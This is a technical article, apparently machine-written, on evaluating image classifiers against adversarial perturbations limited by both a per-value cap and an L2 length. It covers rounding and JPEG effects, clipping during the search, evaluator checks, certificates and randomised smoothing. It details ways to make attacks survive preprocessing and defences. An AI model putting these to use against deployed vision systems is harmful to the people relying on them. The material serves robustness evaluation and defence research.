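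Rounding can't break the cap if the original comes from an 8-bit file and the cap is a whole number of levels. The lowest and highest values the cap allows are then storable levels, so rounding can't move a value past them. But a cap of 0.03 equals 7.65 levels, so a value that has risen by the full cap rounds to a change of eight levels, which exceeds the cap. Lowering the cap to 7/255 prevents this.

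The L2 limit has no such protection. Rounding can lengthen a perturbation or erase it. Whether it does either depends on how the changes compare with half a level. *DMS*, a 2024 paper on practical attacks, therefore rounds differently: up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, even if the nearest level is on the other side. For a 224×224 image in which every value changes by the same amount in the direction of its gradient, the two methods give:

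| Change to each value, in levels | L2 length before rounding | After rounding to the nearest level | After rounding with the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 0.60 | 0.91 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

Rounding with the gradient preserves the faint perturbation but triples its L2 length, so an attack with an L2 limit has to check the length again after rounding.

Rounding also limits how many values an attacker can change under an L2 limit. Each changed value must change by at least one level, so a stored image with an L2 limit of ε2 can differ from its original in at most (255ε2)² values. For ε2 = 0.5, that is 16,256 values, or 10.8 per cent of the values in a 224×224 image. A 32×32 image has fewer values than that, so an attacker can still change all of them.

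#### Rounding during the search

An attack that rounds only at the end has no chance to repair the damage. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, measured this with an attack that looks for the shortest successful perturbation. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the Inception v3 classifier. Every version of the attack succeeded on essentially every image, but the average L2 lengths were very different:

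| When the attack rounds | 20 iterations | 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| After every iteration | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| After every iteration, with adjusted step lengths | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The attack that rounded at the end hardly improved with five times as many iterations. Rounding after every iteration let later steps compensate for earlier rounding errors, but it can also erase a very short step. Zhang and colleagues found this likely for steps with an L2 length below 0.1, so they lengthened those steps to 0.1 in the part of the search where this could happen.

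In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues describe an attack that, in each iteration, scales the perturbation to a chosen L2 length, clamps the image to the valid range and rounds it to 256 levels. The attack shortens the chosen length by 5 per cent when the image fools the model and lengthens it by 5 per cent when it doesn't. They chose 5 per cent to suit the rounding. The smallest possible change to a stored image has a length of 1/255, and 100 successive cuts of 5 per cent reduce a starting length of 1 to about 1.5/255, where rounding can produce that smallest change. On ImageNet, the attack with 300 iterations fooled Inception v3 on all 1,000 test images, with an average length of 0.37, so rounding is a weak defence against an attacker who plans for it.

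Bonnet and colleagues instead correct the image after the attack has finished. They point out that some networks can be fooled by perturbations so faint that rounding can undo them. For each value, their method considers a few whole levels near the unrounded result. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each level would help fool the model, then picks the level that best balances this against how detectable the change is. A search then adjusts the weight between the two, testing the rounded image on the real model each time. A reported success therefore applies to the stored file, not only to the numbers in memory.

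Much coarser rounding does interfere with attacks. *Dithering Defense*, a 2026 paper, reduces images to a few levels per channel and spreads each rounding error over neighbouring pixels to preserve local brightness. In its six examples, 20 levels (about 13/255 apart) left the adversarial effect intact, six levels weakened it, and three levels (127.5/255 apart) restored the correct label every time. Six images are too few to estimate how well the defence works.

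### JPEG compression and resizing

JPEG compression causes a different kind of rounding error. It divides the image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Rounding one strength changes values throughout the block, so JPEG can push a value past the cap even when the cap is a whole number of levels.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a model that reads text from document pages. The attack sees only the text that the model returns. It clips each test image to the cap and the valid range, rounds it to 8 bits and saves it as a JPEG at quality 95 before the model reads it. Sun, Li and colleagues note that the decoded image can exceed the cap, and they state whether they measured each norm before or after compression. JPEG also changes unattacked images, so a norm measured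 after compression includes the codec's changes as well as the attacker's.

The attack estimates gradients by comparing the model's output for two slightly different images. If the difference is too small, rounding and compression remove it, and the comparison gives no information. In a pilot with a cap of 8/255, the attack met the strict criterion for success on none of nine pages. It was also limited to 181 queries per page, so the failure doesn't show that JPEG compression stopped it.

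*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives better evidence about compression. It tests three detectors of AI-generated images on attacked images that were then compressed or blurred. JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved the detectors' average performance under attack. Stronger compression harmed the detectors enough to outweigh that benefit, and blur had a similar effect. In general, the detectors still misclassified the attacked images.

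An attacker can also prepare for compression. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of compression as a defence, reports that Guo and colleagues argued JPEG was very effective, and that Shin and Song then bypassed it entirely by making JPEG differentiable, which let the attack compute gradients through it. Ordinary rounding blocks those gradients because its output is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

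The straight-through estimator is a common way around this. It rounds normally when computing the image but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses it to protect people's photographs with perturbations, capped at 8/255, that are meant to survive JPEG compression and disrupt the training of deepfake generators. The paper presents this use of the estimator as new, but earlier attacks on other defences had already used the real model for the forward pass and an approximation for its gradient.

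Resizing is easier to analyse than JPEG because most methods compute each new value as a weighted average of old ones, so the change to the resized image is just the resized perturbation. Halving the width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels removes a fine chequerboard of +8 and −8 levels but leaves a uniform change of +8 intact. The average of four changes can't exceed the largest of them, so the cap still holds relative to the resized original, and the L2 length falls by at least half. Bicubic resizing gives some pixels negative weights, so it can push a change past the cap. With either method, the new values usually fall between the 256 levels and must be rounded again before the image is saved.

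## Must the limits be enforced during the search or only at the end?

An attack that ignores the per-value cap during the search can still produce a feasible image by clipping the finished perturbation once, because clipping never breaks the L2 limit. But clipping only at the end makes the attack a weaker test of the model, because it shrinks the largest changes and no later step uses the freed L2 length on other values.

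Consider a linear model of a 32×32 colour image in which 50 values have weight 10 and the other 3,022 have weight 1. With a cap of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5, the results are:

| | Change to the 50 values, in levels | Change to the other 3,022, in levels | L2 length | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under the L2 limit alone | 14.2 | 1.42 | 0.5 | 44.8 |
| The same perturbation, clipped afterwards | 8 | 1.42 | 0.379 | 32.6 |
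| Best under both limits | 8 | 2.08 | 0.5 | 40.3 |

Clipping only at the end leaves about a quarter of the allowed L2 length unused, and the gain falls 19 per cent short of the best possible. An attack that clips at every step recovers most of this loss, because later steps can enlarge the 3,022 changes that were not clipped.

Clipping only at the end can weaken an attack far more under an L1 limit, which restricts the sum of the absolute changes. The best L1 attack on a linear model puts as much of the change as it can into the value with the largest weight. Suppose the weights are (3, 2, 1), the L1 limit is 1, and the three values are black, so each can rise by 1. The best perturbation is (1, 0, 0), with a gain of 3. Clipping it to a cap of 0.4 leaves (0.4, 0, 0), with a gain of 1.2, but the best perturbation under both limits is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), with a gain of 2.2.

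### How much of an L1 attack survives a cap?

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, used real classifiers to measure the effect of a cap, but combined it with an L1 limit rather than an L2 limit. In the main comparison, the L1 limit was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet.

The experiment used three attacks: L1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN-L1, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Each attack ran once without a cap and then with caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. In the capped runs, the attacks used bisection to compute an exact projection onto the L1 limit, the cap and the valid range together. The success rate covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and a result counted as a success only if it satisfied every limit.

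With six models that had no adversarial training, this gave 18 combinations of model and attack. For each one, Shirian and colleagues picked the tightest cap that kept at least 95 per cent of the uncapped success rate. Every combination had such a cap at 32/255 or below, and the median was 8/255. These are six of the 18:

| Model | Attack | Selected cap | Success without a cap | Success with the cap |
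|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L1-APGD | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | FMN-L1 | 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L1-APGD | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | L1-APGD | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | FMN-L1 | 16/255 | 76.0% | 74.0% |

At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97 per cent of their success. The selection rule guarantees at least 95 per cent, so the size of the caps is more informative. The median cap was 8/255, and it rose to 32/255 when the rule required 99 per cent.

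SLIDE used its original approximate projection without a cap and the exact projection with one, so its results mix the effects of the cap and the projection. The better projection may have offset part of the performance loss caused by the cap.

The capped attacks succeeded by spreading their changes over more values. With the cap, the median largest change fell by 80 per cent, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. This number is ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when k values change equally and the rest don't change. To check that the capped attacks weren't just making smaller changes overall, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attacks with exactly the L1 length that each successful capped perturbation had used. For L1-APGD on ResNet-50, the cap lowered the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the effective number of changed values from 215 to 1,770.

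#### Clipping at the end

The direct test of post-hoc clipping used 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18, an L1 limit of 4 and a cap of 16/255:

| Attack | Success when clipped once at the end | Success with the cap enforced during the search |
|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN-L1 | 3.8% | 91.9% |

The differences are 45 and 88 percentage points. An evaluator relying on the clipped L1-APGD images would report that the model withstood the attack on 53 per cent of the images, when the correct figure is at most 8 per cent.

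FMN-L1 is probably affected more because its perturbations move the image only just past the decision boundary, so almost any reduction in them moves it back. The 88-point difference therefore partly reflects how fragile minimum-size perturbations are.

Enforcing the limits during the search seems to matter much more than projecting exactly. In Shirian and Vadaei's earlier experiment, switching to the exact projection made almost no difference, although that experiment used different models and a different attack.

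The search may even exceed the limits for a while. In one version of L1-APGD, Croce and Hein allow three times the L1 limit for the first 30 per cent of the iterations, twice the limit for the next 30 per cent, and only the limit itself for the last 40 per cent. They project the perturbation onto the smaller set each time the limit shrinks. Unlike clipping after the search, this leaves the attack many iterations to recover any effectiveness lost in the projection.

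#### What carries over to an L2 limit?

The same mechanism applies to an L2 limit with a cap, but the percentages from these experiments don't show how much an L2 attack would lose. L1 attacks concentrate their changes, so a cap removes a lot from them. L2 attacks usually spread their changes more, so clipping may remove little or nothing.

Every attack that succeeds under an L1 limit of 4 and a cap of 8/255 also succeeds under the combined budget of the same cap and an L2 limit of 0.5. With a cap of ε∞, δᵢ² is at most ε∞|δᵢ|, so the squared L2 length is at most the cap times the L1 length. The L2 length under the first pair of limits is therefore at most 0.354. L1-APGD succeeded under those limits on 93 per cent of images against the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10, so that model can withstand the combined budget on at most 7 per cent of the images it normally classifies correctly.

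#### Adversarially trained models

The results were less regular for four models with adversarial training. The tightest caps that kept 95 per cent of the uncapped success were:

| Data set | Trained against | L1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L1 attacks | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity attacks | None | 64/255 |
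| ImageNet | L-infinity attacks | None | 4/255 |

"None" means that even the loosest cap, 64/255, reduced L1-APGD's success by more than 5 per cent. This may be because L-infinity training makes a model robust to small changes to every value but not to large changes to a few. An L1 attack would then depend on the large changes that a cap prevents.

The 4/255 result for SLIDE is weak evidence that the cap reduces attack success only slightly on ImageNet, because without a cap SLIDE succeeded on only 44 of the 731 images (6 per cent), whereas L1-APGD succeeded on 21 per cent.

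### Did the capped images look closer to the originals?

Shirian and colleagues also measured LPIPS and DISTS, two perceptual distances that use the internal features of a neural network to compare images. They did this for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at the selected caps:

| Attack | Cap | Median LPIPS without and with the cap | Median DISTS without and with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 4/255 | 0.0155, 0.0049 | 0.0194, 0.0074 |
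| SLIDE | 8/255 | 0.0098, 0.0073 | 0.0126, 0.0104 |
| FMN-L1 | 8/255 | 0.0041, 0.0025 | 0.0065, 0.0044 |

Both distances fell for all three attacks, by between 18 and 68 per cent. They also fell on images that the attack fooled both with and without the cap, so the drop doesn't come from a change in which images the attack fooled. The choice of attack also mattered, since FMN-L1 without a cap had a lower LPIPS than L1-APGD with one.

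Shirian and colleagues call the results consistent with less noticeable perturbations, but caution that these measurements don't show the changes are invisible to people. Computed distances can't establish the threshold of human visibility. The largest change also had a modest rank correlation with the two distances across all the successful images, at 0.34 for LPIPS and 0.42 for DISTS.

### Why did a tighter cap sometimes raise success?

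Against the ImageNet model ViT-B/16, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5 per cent of images without a cap, 78.75 per cent with a cap of 32/255 and 67.25 per cent with a cap of 4/255. Every perturbation allowed under a cap is also allowed without one, so the uncapped search must have missed successful perturbations on at least 122 of the 800 images.

A limit affects the path a search takes as well as where it may end. Without a cap, an L1 attack can put much of its budget into a few values early and run out of steps before it finds a better combination. A cap forces it to try more values. This is a plausible explanation for the ViT result, but Shirian and colleagues didn't test it directly.

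They did test whether more searching would shrink such a gap, using 700 ImageNet images and ResNet-50:

| Search | Success without a cap | Success with a cap of 64/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD, one run | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| L1-APGD, best of five runs | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| FMN-L1, 500 steps | 90.3% | 95.0% |

Five runs of L1-APGD halved the gap, as one would expect if limited search caused it, but didn't close it. Of the 700 images, the attack succeeded on 643 both with and without the cap, on 18 only with it, and on four only without it. Any perturbation allowed with the cap is also allowed without it, so successful uncapped perturbations exist for all 665 images. The uncapped success rate is therefore at least 95 per cent, higher than the measured 92.4 per cent.

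The same reasoning weakens one of the 18 main results. For ViT-B/16, the 4/255 cap kept 106 per cent of L1-APGD's uncapped success but only 85 per cent of its success with a 32/255 cap, so it would fail the 95 per cent rule against that better baseline.

A cap can help or hinder the search. Removing the cap from Shirian and Vadaei's attack lowered its success rate from 19.6 to 18.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 36.8 to 40.4 per cent on ImageNet. An evaluator who tests several caps should count an image as broken under a loose cap if any attack has broken it under a tighter one, with the other limits unchanged. Otherwise the loose-cap result overstates robustness.

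### What should an evaluator check?

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, count an attack as successful on an image only if the model gives the wrong label and that image's perturbation is within the limit. For a combined budget, the final check on each image becomes:

```
s = reload(save(x + δ))
change = s - x
feasible = max|change| ≤ ε∞ + tolerance
           and length(change) ≤ ε2 + tolerance
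           and every value of s is between 0 and 1
broken = feasible and label(model(s)) ≠ y
```

The final check has to use the saved image because rounding can change both the perturbation's norms and the model's predicted label. If an evaluator checks only the unsaved image, some reported successes may exceed a limit or no longer fool the model once saved. Counting these as successes makes the model look less robust than it is.

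#### Norms for each image

Attack code usually processes images in batches. The L2 attack in Torchattacks correctly computes a separate length for each image. If code scaled the perturbations for a batch of 128 images to a combined length of 0.5, each would have a length of only about 0.044 if all were equally long. The attack would be far too weak, and the model would look more robust than it is. Dividing each image's gradient by the gradient length of the whole batch similarly weakens the attack on images with small gradients, because those images barely change.

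Checking only the average L2 length in a batch can overstate an attack's success rate. Some perturbations can exceed the L2 limit while the average stays within it, and the evaluation then wrongly counts their successes. This mistake is less likely with the per-value limit because clipping treats each value separately.

#### Random starts and momentum

A random start that satisfies one limit can exceed the other. If an attack draws the change to each value uniformly between -8/255 and 8/255, the perturbation of a 32×32 colour image has an L2 length of about 1.0, twice the usual limit of 0.5. The attack should project this start onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both limits before it tests any image.

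Momentum can also take an image outside the limits, which is why APGD projects a second time after applying it. Shirian and Vadaei add momentum to the gradient before taking the step, so one projection afterwards is enough.

Leaving out the projection can bias measured robustness in either direction. If the evaluation accepts images that exceed the limits, the model looks less robust than it is. If the final check rejects them, the model can look more robust than it is, because a correct attack might have found successful images within the limits from the same originals.

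#### Numerical tolerance

Computers round decimal numbers, so a perturbation on the edge of a limit can exceed it slightly. Shirian and Vadaei found excesses of up to about 0.00000006 and checked their projections with a tolerance of 0.000002, which is about one two-thousandth of an intensity level.

Attacks often use the whole budget, so a check with no tolerance may reject many valid attacks and make the model look more robust. A tolerance of one whole level would in effect raise a cap of 8/255 to 9/255 and make the model look less robust.

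#### The search itself

These checks detect successful images that exceed the limits, but not searches that were too weak. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found that many return the last image of the search, even if an earlier one was better. Keeping the best image within the limits avoids overstating robustness in this way.

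They also scored each implementation by how close it came, across all perturbation sizes, to the best results any attack had found. On CIFAR-10 with an L1 limit, APGD scored 90.9 per cent in one software library and 26 per cent in another. The second library defaulted to five random starts instead of one, which used up the fixed allowance of model evaluations too early. On ImageNet with an L2 limit, APGD scored 95.9 per cent in one library and 36.2 per cent in its original code, which used a different loss function.

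A simple test for a faulty attack is to remove the size limits and keep only the valid range. The attack can then replace the image with any other, so it should always succeed. Cinà and colleagues treat a lower success rate as a sign that the attack has been applied incorrectly. In their CIFAR-10 tests, one library's version of an L2 attack called BB had a success rate of only 38 per cent.

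## What does robustness within the combined budget prove?

A model is robust within the combined budget on a given image if it gives the correct label under every perturbation that satisfies both the cap and the L2 limit. This robustness proves less than robustness within either limit alone, because it doesn't cover perturbations that satisfy only one of the limits.

### Intersection and union

An attacker who must satisfy both limits chooses from the intersection of the two balls. In papers on "multi-norm robustness", the attacker usually has to satisfy only one of the limits and can choose from the union, so the reported scores don't measure robustness within the combined budget.

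Every perturbation within the combined budget satisfies both limits, so a model that is robust under either limit alone is also robust within the combined budget. The converse does not hold. In the earlier linear example with weights (2, 1), an attacker could shift the score by at most 2.2 under both limits, but by 2.236 or more under either limit alone. An image that scores 2.21 therefore keeps its label within the combined budget but can lose it under either limit alone.

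Over a whole test set, the true robust accuracies always fall in this order:

union ≤ lower single-limit accuracy ≤ higher single-limit accuracy ≤ combined budget.

### The balls inside the combined budget

Robustness within the combined budget does imply robustness to two smaller balls:

- **An L2 ball of radius min(ε2, ε∞).** A perturbation in this ball satisfies the L2 limit. It also satisfies the cap, because no single value can change by more than the length of the whole perturbation.
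- **An L-infinity ball of radius min(ε∞, ε2/√d).** A perturbation in this ball satisfies the cap. Its length is at most √d times its largest change, so it also satisfies the L2 limit.

When both limits restrict the attacker, neither ball can be larger and still fit within the combined budget. A slightly larger L2 ball would contain a perturbation that changes one value by more than the cap, and a slightly larger L-infinity ball would contain one that changes every value and exceeds the L2 limit.

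| | 32×32 image, cap 8/255, L2 limit 0.5 | 224×224 image, cap 4/255, L2 limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the L2 ball | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| As a share of the L2 limit | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Radius of the L-infinity ball | 2.3/255 | 2.0/255 |
| As a share of the cap | 29% | 49% |

The L2 radius is small because the ball includes perturbations that change only one value. The combined budget still includes perturbations up to the full L2 limit if they are spread widely enough that no value changes by more than the cap.

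Evaluators can test robustness within the combined budget using existing attacks that have a single, smaller limit. On a 32×32 colour image, a perturbation that changes each value by at most 2/255 has an L2 length of at most 0.435, so any successful attack at 2/255 also succeeds within the combined budget of 8/255 per value and 0.5 in L2 length.

### Training against the union

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to a union of perturbation balls can be impossible even when robustness to each ball alone is achievable. In their example, a classifier has to recover a label of +1 or −1 from one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability p₀. Each weak feature is η times the label, where η is small, plus zero-mean random noise with variance 1.

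An L-infinity attacker with a cap of 2η can shift every weak feature's average to the opposite class's average. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature. Whichever features the classifier relies on, its average error against the two attackers is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same label.

The intersection is much easier to defend in the same example. If the attacker must satisfy both the cap and the L1 limit, and 2η is less than 1, the attacker can't flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature keeps an accuracy of p₀. Both conclusions also hold if an L2 limit of 2 replaces the L1 limit. The union is no easier to defend, because the L2 ball contains the L1 ball, and the cap still protects the strong feature in the intersection.

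Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks on handwritten digits, with a cap of 0.3, an L2 limit of 2 and an L1 limit of 10. Their "max" strategy trained on whichever attack was strongest for each image:

| Trained against | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Strongest of the three | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

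A single network that matched each specialist on its own norm could reach at most 71.8 per cent on the union, but the best single network reached 52.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with a cap of 4/255 and an L1 limit of about 7.8, the maximum was 66.2 per cent and the best single network reached 61.1 per cent.

The "max" strategy runs a separate attack for each norm and compares the finished results. Maini and colleagues compared the norms at every step. Their attack takes one step for each norm from the current perturbation, projects each result onto the matching ball and keeps the one with the highest loss. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a cap of 0.03, an L2 limit of 0.5 and an L1 limit of 12. Their method reached 47.0 per cent accuracy on the union, compared with 34.9 per cent for the "max" strategy and 40.6 per cent for training on all three attacks at once. A network trained only against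 L-infinity attacks reached 15.6 per cent.

Later methods have improved on this, though progress is slow on harder data sets. *RAMP* (2024) reports union accuracies of 53.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 29.1 per cent on ImageNet. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to a suitable mix of expert networks, reports 18.23 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21 per cent for Maini and colleagues' method. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, it reports 39.65 per cent, compared with 35.84 per cent for theirs.

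The choice of limits can make a union test easier than it sounds. *S2O* (2026) claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of limits, one of which combines a cap of 2/255 with an L2 limit of 0.5. At those sizes the whole L-infinity ball lies inside the L2 ball, so a perfect L2 attack would find any weakness that the L-infinity attack could.

*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Robustness was on average 23.5 percentage points lower when each model was scored on its worst norm instead of on L-infinity alone, and models trained against L-infinity attacks were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. An L-infinity score is therefore a poor guide to robustness against a union of norms, where the attacker can use whichever norm works best. The combined budget doesn't have this problem, because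 adding an L2 limit to a per-value cap only reduces the set of perturbations the attacker can use.

Training for the combined budget is also simpler because it needs one PGD attack with the exact projection, whereas the compute for separate attacks grows in proportion to the number of norms.

### Failed attacks and proofs

All these accuracies come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on true robustness. A better attack can lower them. RobustBench records several cases on CIFAR-10 in which further attacks did so, with a cap of 8/255 or very slightly less:

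| Model | Under AutoAttack | After further attacks |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| DenseNet-121 with k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after adversarial training. The stronger attack replaced it with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. For the neural ODE model, the evaluators generated perturbations using the network it was based on, then applied them to the model.

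Tramèr and Boneh traced one such failure to gradient masking. Their L-infinity-trained network learned filters that output zero until a pixel's brightness passes a threshold. Most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are black, so an attacker with a cap on each pixel's change can't activate most of these filters. An L2 attacker can, by changing a few pixels a lot, but the gradient is zero below the threshold and doesn't guide PGD toward those changes. Attacks that don't use gradients still succeed. The same mechanism probably explains why the Boundary Attack did so much more damage than L2 PGD to Maini and colleagues' digit network.

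A certificate proves that a network's classification of an image stays the same under every perturbation in a set, including those that no attack has tried. RobustBench lists a five-layer network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent at 8/255, and its accuracy under attack is 32.64 per cent. Its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, so about 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. The network sacrifices standard accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered images) for this guarantee, reaching only 44.73 per cent.

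That proof also covers every combined budget with a cap of 8/255, whatever the L2 limit, because a certificate for either ball is enough for the combined budget. Tramèr and Boneh expected certificates to become even weaker when they have to cover several types of perturbation. That problem affects the union of the balls, which needs a certificate for each one.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces L2 certificates for large networks without analysing their internal structure. It turns an ordinary classifier f into a smoothed classifier g.

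1. **Add noise.** Make many copies of the image x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of each copy.
2. **Take a vote.** Classify every copy with f. The smoothed classifier g(x) returns the most common label.
3. **Bound the probability.** Let p be the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy. Calculate a lower bound on p from a fresh set of copies, at a chosen confidence level such as 99.9 per cent.
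4. **Compute the radius.** If the lower bound exceeds one half, g keeps its label for every perturbation with an L2 length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where p now stands for the lower bound. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula comes from asking how much a perturbation δ could reduce the label's probability. Adding δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Some region of the space of images receives the label, and that region has probability p under the original cloud. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the region that loses the most probability under the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image in the direction of δ. After the move, the region's probability is

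Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This probability stays above one half, and the label keeps its majority, as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). No other region with the same starting probability can lose more.

For a linear classifier with two labels, the formula's worst-case radius is the actual safe radius. The one-pixel classifier from earlier sections has a weight length of 7 and gives the original pixel a score of 0.55. With σ = 0.1, noise leaves the label unchanged with probability p = Φ(0.55/0.7), or about 0.784. If p were known exactly, the formula would give R = 0.1 × 0.786, or about 0.079, which matches the safe radius calculated earlier.

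#### Covering the combined budget

The longest perturbation in the combined budget has length min(ε2, ε∞√d). An L2 certificate therefore covers the whole budget if

min(ε2, ε∞√d) < R.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and 9,850 of 10,000 noisy copies of a 32×32 colour image receive the correct label. The 99.9 per cent lower bound on p is about 0.981, and Φ⁻¹(0.981) is about 2.07, so R is about 0.52. With a per-value cap of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5, the longest allowed perturbation has length min(0.5, 1.74) = 0.5, which is less than R, so the certificate covers the combined budget.

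The L2 certificate doesn't cover every perturbation allowed by the per-value cap alone, since these can have an L2 length of up to 1.74. Dividing the certified radius R by √d converts it to an L-infinity radius, which is 2.4/255 for this image. For a 224×224 image, the same R gives only 0.34/255, less than one intensity level. The model may be robust to larger changes in every value, but the L2 certificate can't prove it.

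More noise gives a larger radius only if f still recognises the images. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, the 99.9 per cent lower bound on p limits R to about 3.8σ. The noise must therefore be at least this strong:

| Limits to cover | Image | Required R | Minimum σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap 8/255 and L2 limit 0.5 | 32×32 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
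| Cap 8/255 alone | 32×32 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| Cap 4/255 and L2 limit 3.0 | 224×224 | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| Cap 4/255 alone | 224×224 | 6.09 | 1.60 |

Image values run only from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.60 would obscure the image. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 3 would take about seven billion noisy copies, even if the classifier gave them all the same label. Adding a small enough L2 limit can therefore bring a budget within the range that smoothing can realistically certify.

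The certificate applies only to g, so an organisation that deploys f alone gets no protection from it. Deploying g means classifying many noisy copies of the image for every prediction. The proof is also statistical, so at 99.9 per cent confidence the procedure can give a wrong radius on up to one image in a thousand on average.

### Current robust accuracy

The best figures at the standard limits come from attacks:

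| Data set and limit | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cap 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, cap 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The first row is RobustBench's leading entry, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first on CIFAR-10. The other two rows come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust models on the leaderboard. Both are for MeanSparse models. The stronger attacks on CIFAR-10 lowered the scores of two other MeanSparse models by 2.2 and 3.1 points, so these two scores may also be too high.

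The leaderboard is incomplete. Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024. It also omits a one-billion-parameter model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which reports 71.0 per cent L-infinity robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. That is well above 62.12 per cent, but the two figures are comparable only if they were measured at the same cap.

None of the leaderboard's four tracks uses a combined budget, and accuracy under one can't be inferred from the published scores. True accuracy within both a cap of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5 is at least the true accuracy within the L2 limit alone. But 87.28 per cent is an upper bound on true accuracy within the L2 limit, so it doesn't give a lower bound on accuracy within both limits.

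Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared each robust model with a normally trained model of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models' standard accuracy was lower by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8/255, 3.5 points with an L2 limit of 0.5, and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The individual gaps are rough because many of the CIFAR comparisons use a related architecture when no published figure exists for the exact one.

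### Which attackers obey these limits?

Whether this loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends partly on whether attackers would stay within the limits. Gilmer and colleagues argued that many have no reason to. The boxing streamer in their example only needs a picture that people will watch and a filter will miss. That requirement doesn't limit the change to each value or the length of the whole perturbation.

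Some attackers don't need to perturb an image. The leading CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.3 per cent of unaltered test images. If an attacker can submit 20 different images of the same kind, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one fools the model is about 73 per cent. Robust accuracy doesn't measure this chance, because it is calculated on images that the attacker can perturb but not choose.

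Simple changes that exceed the norm limits can also greatly reduce accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 71.0 per cent accuracy when the attacker could change each value by at most 4/255, but only 8.9 per cent when the attacker could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to three pixels. Rotation changes many values by far more than 4/255, yet people usually still recognise the object.

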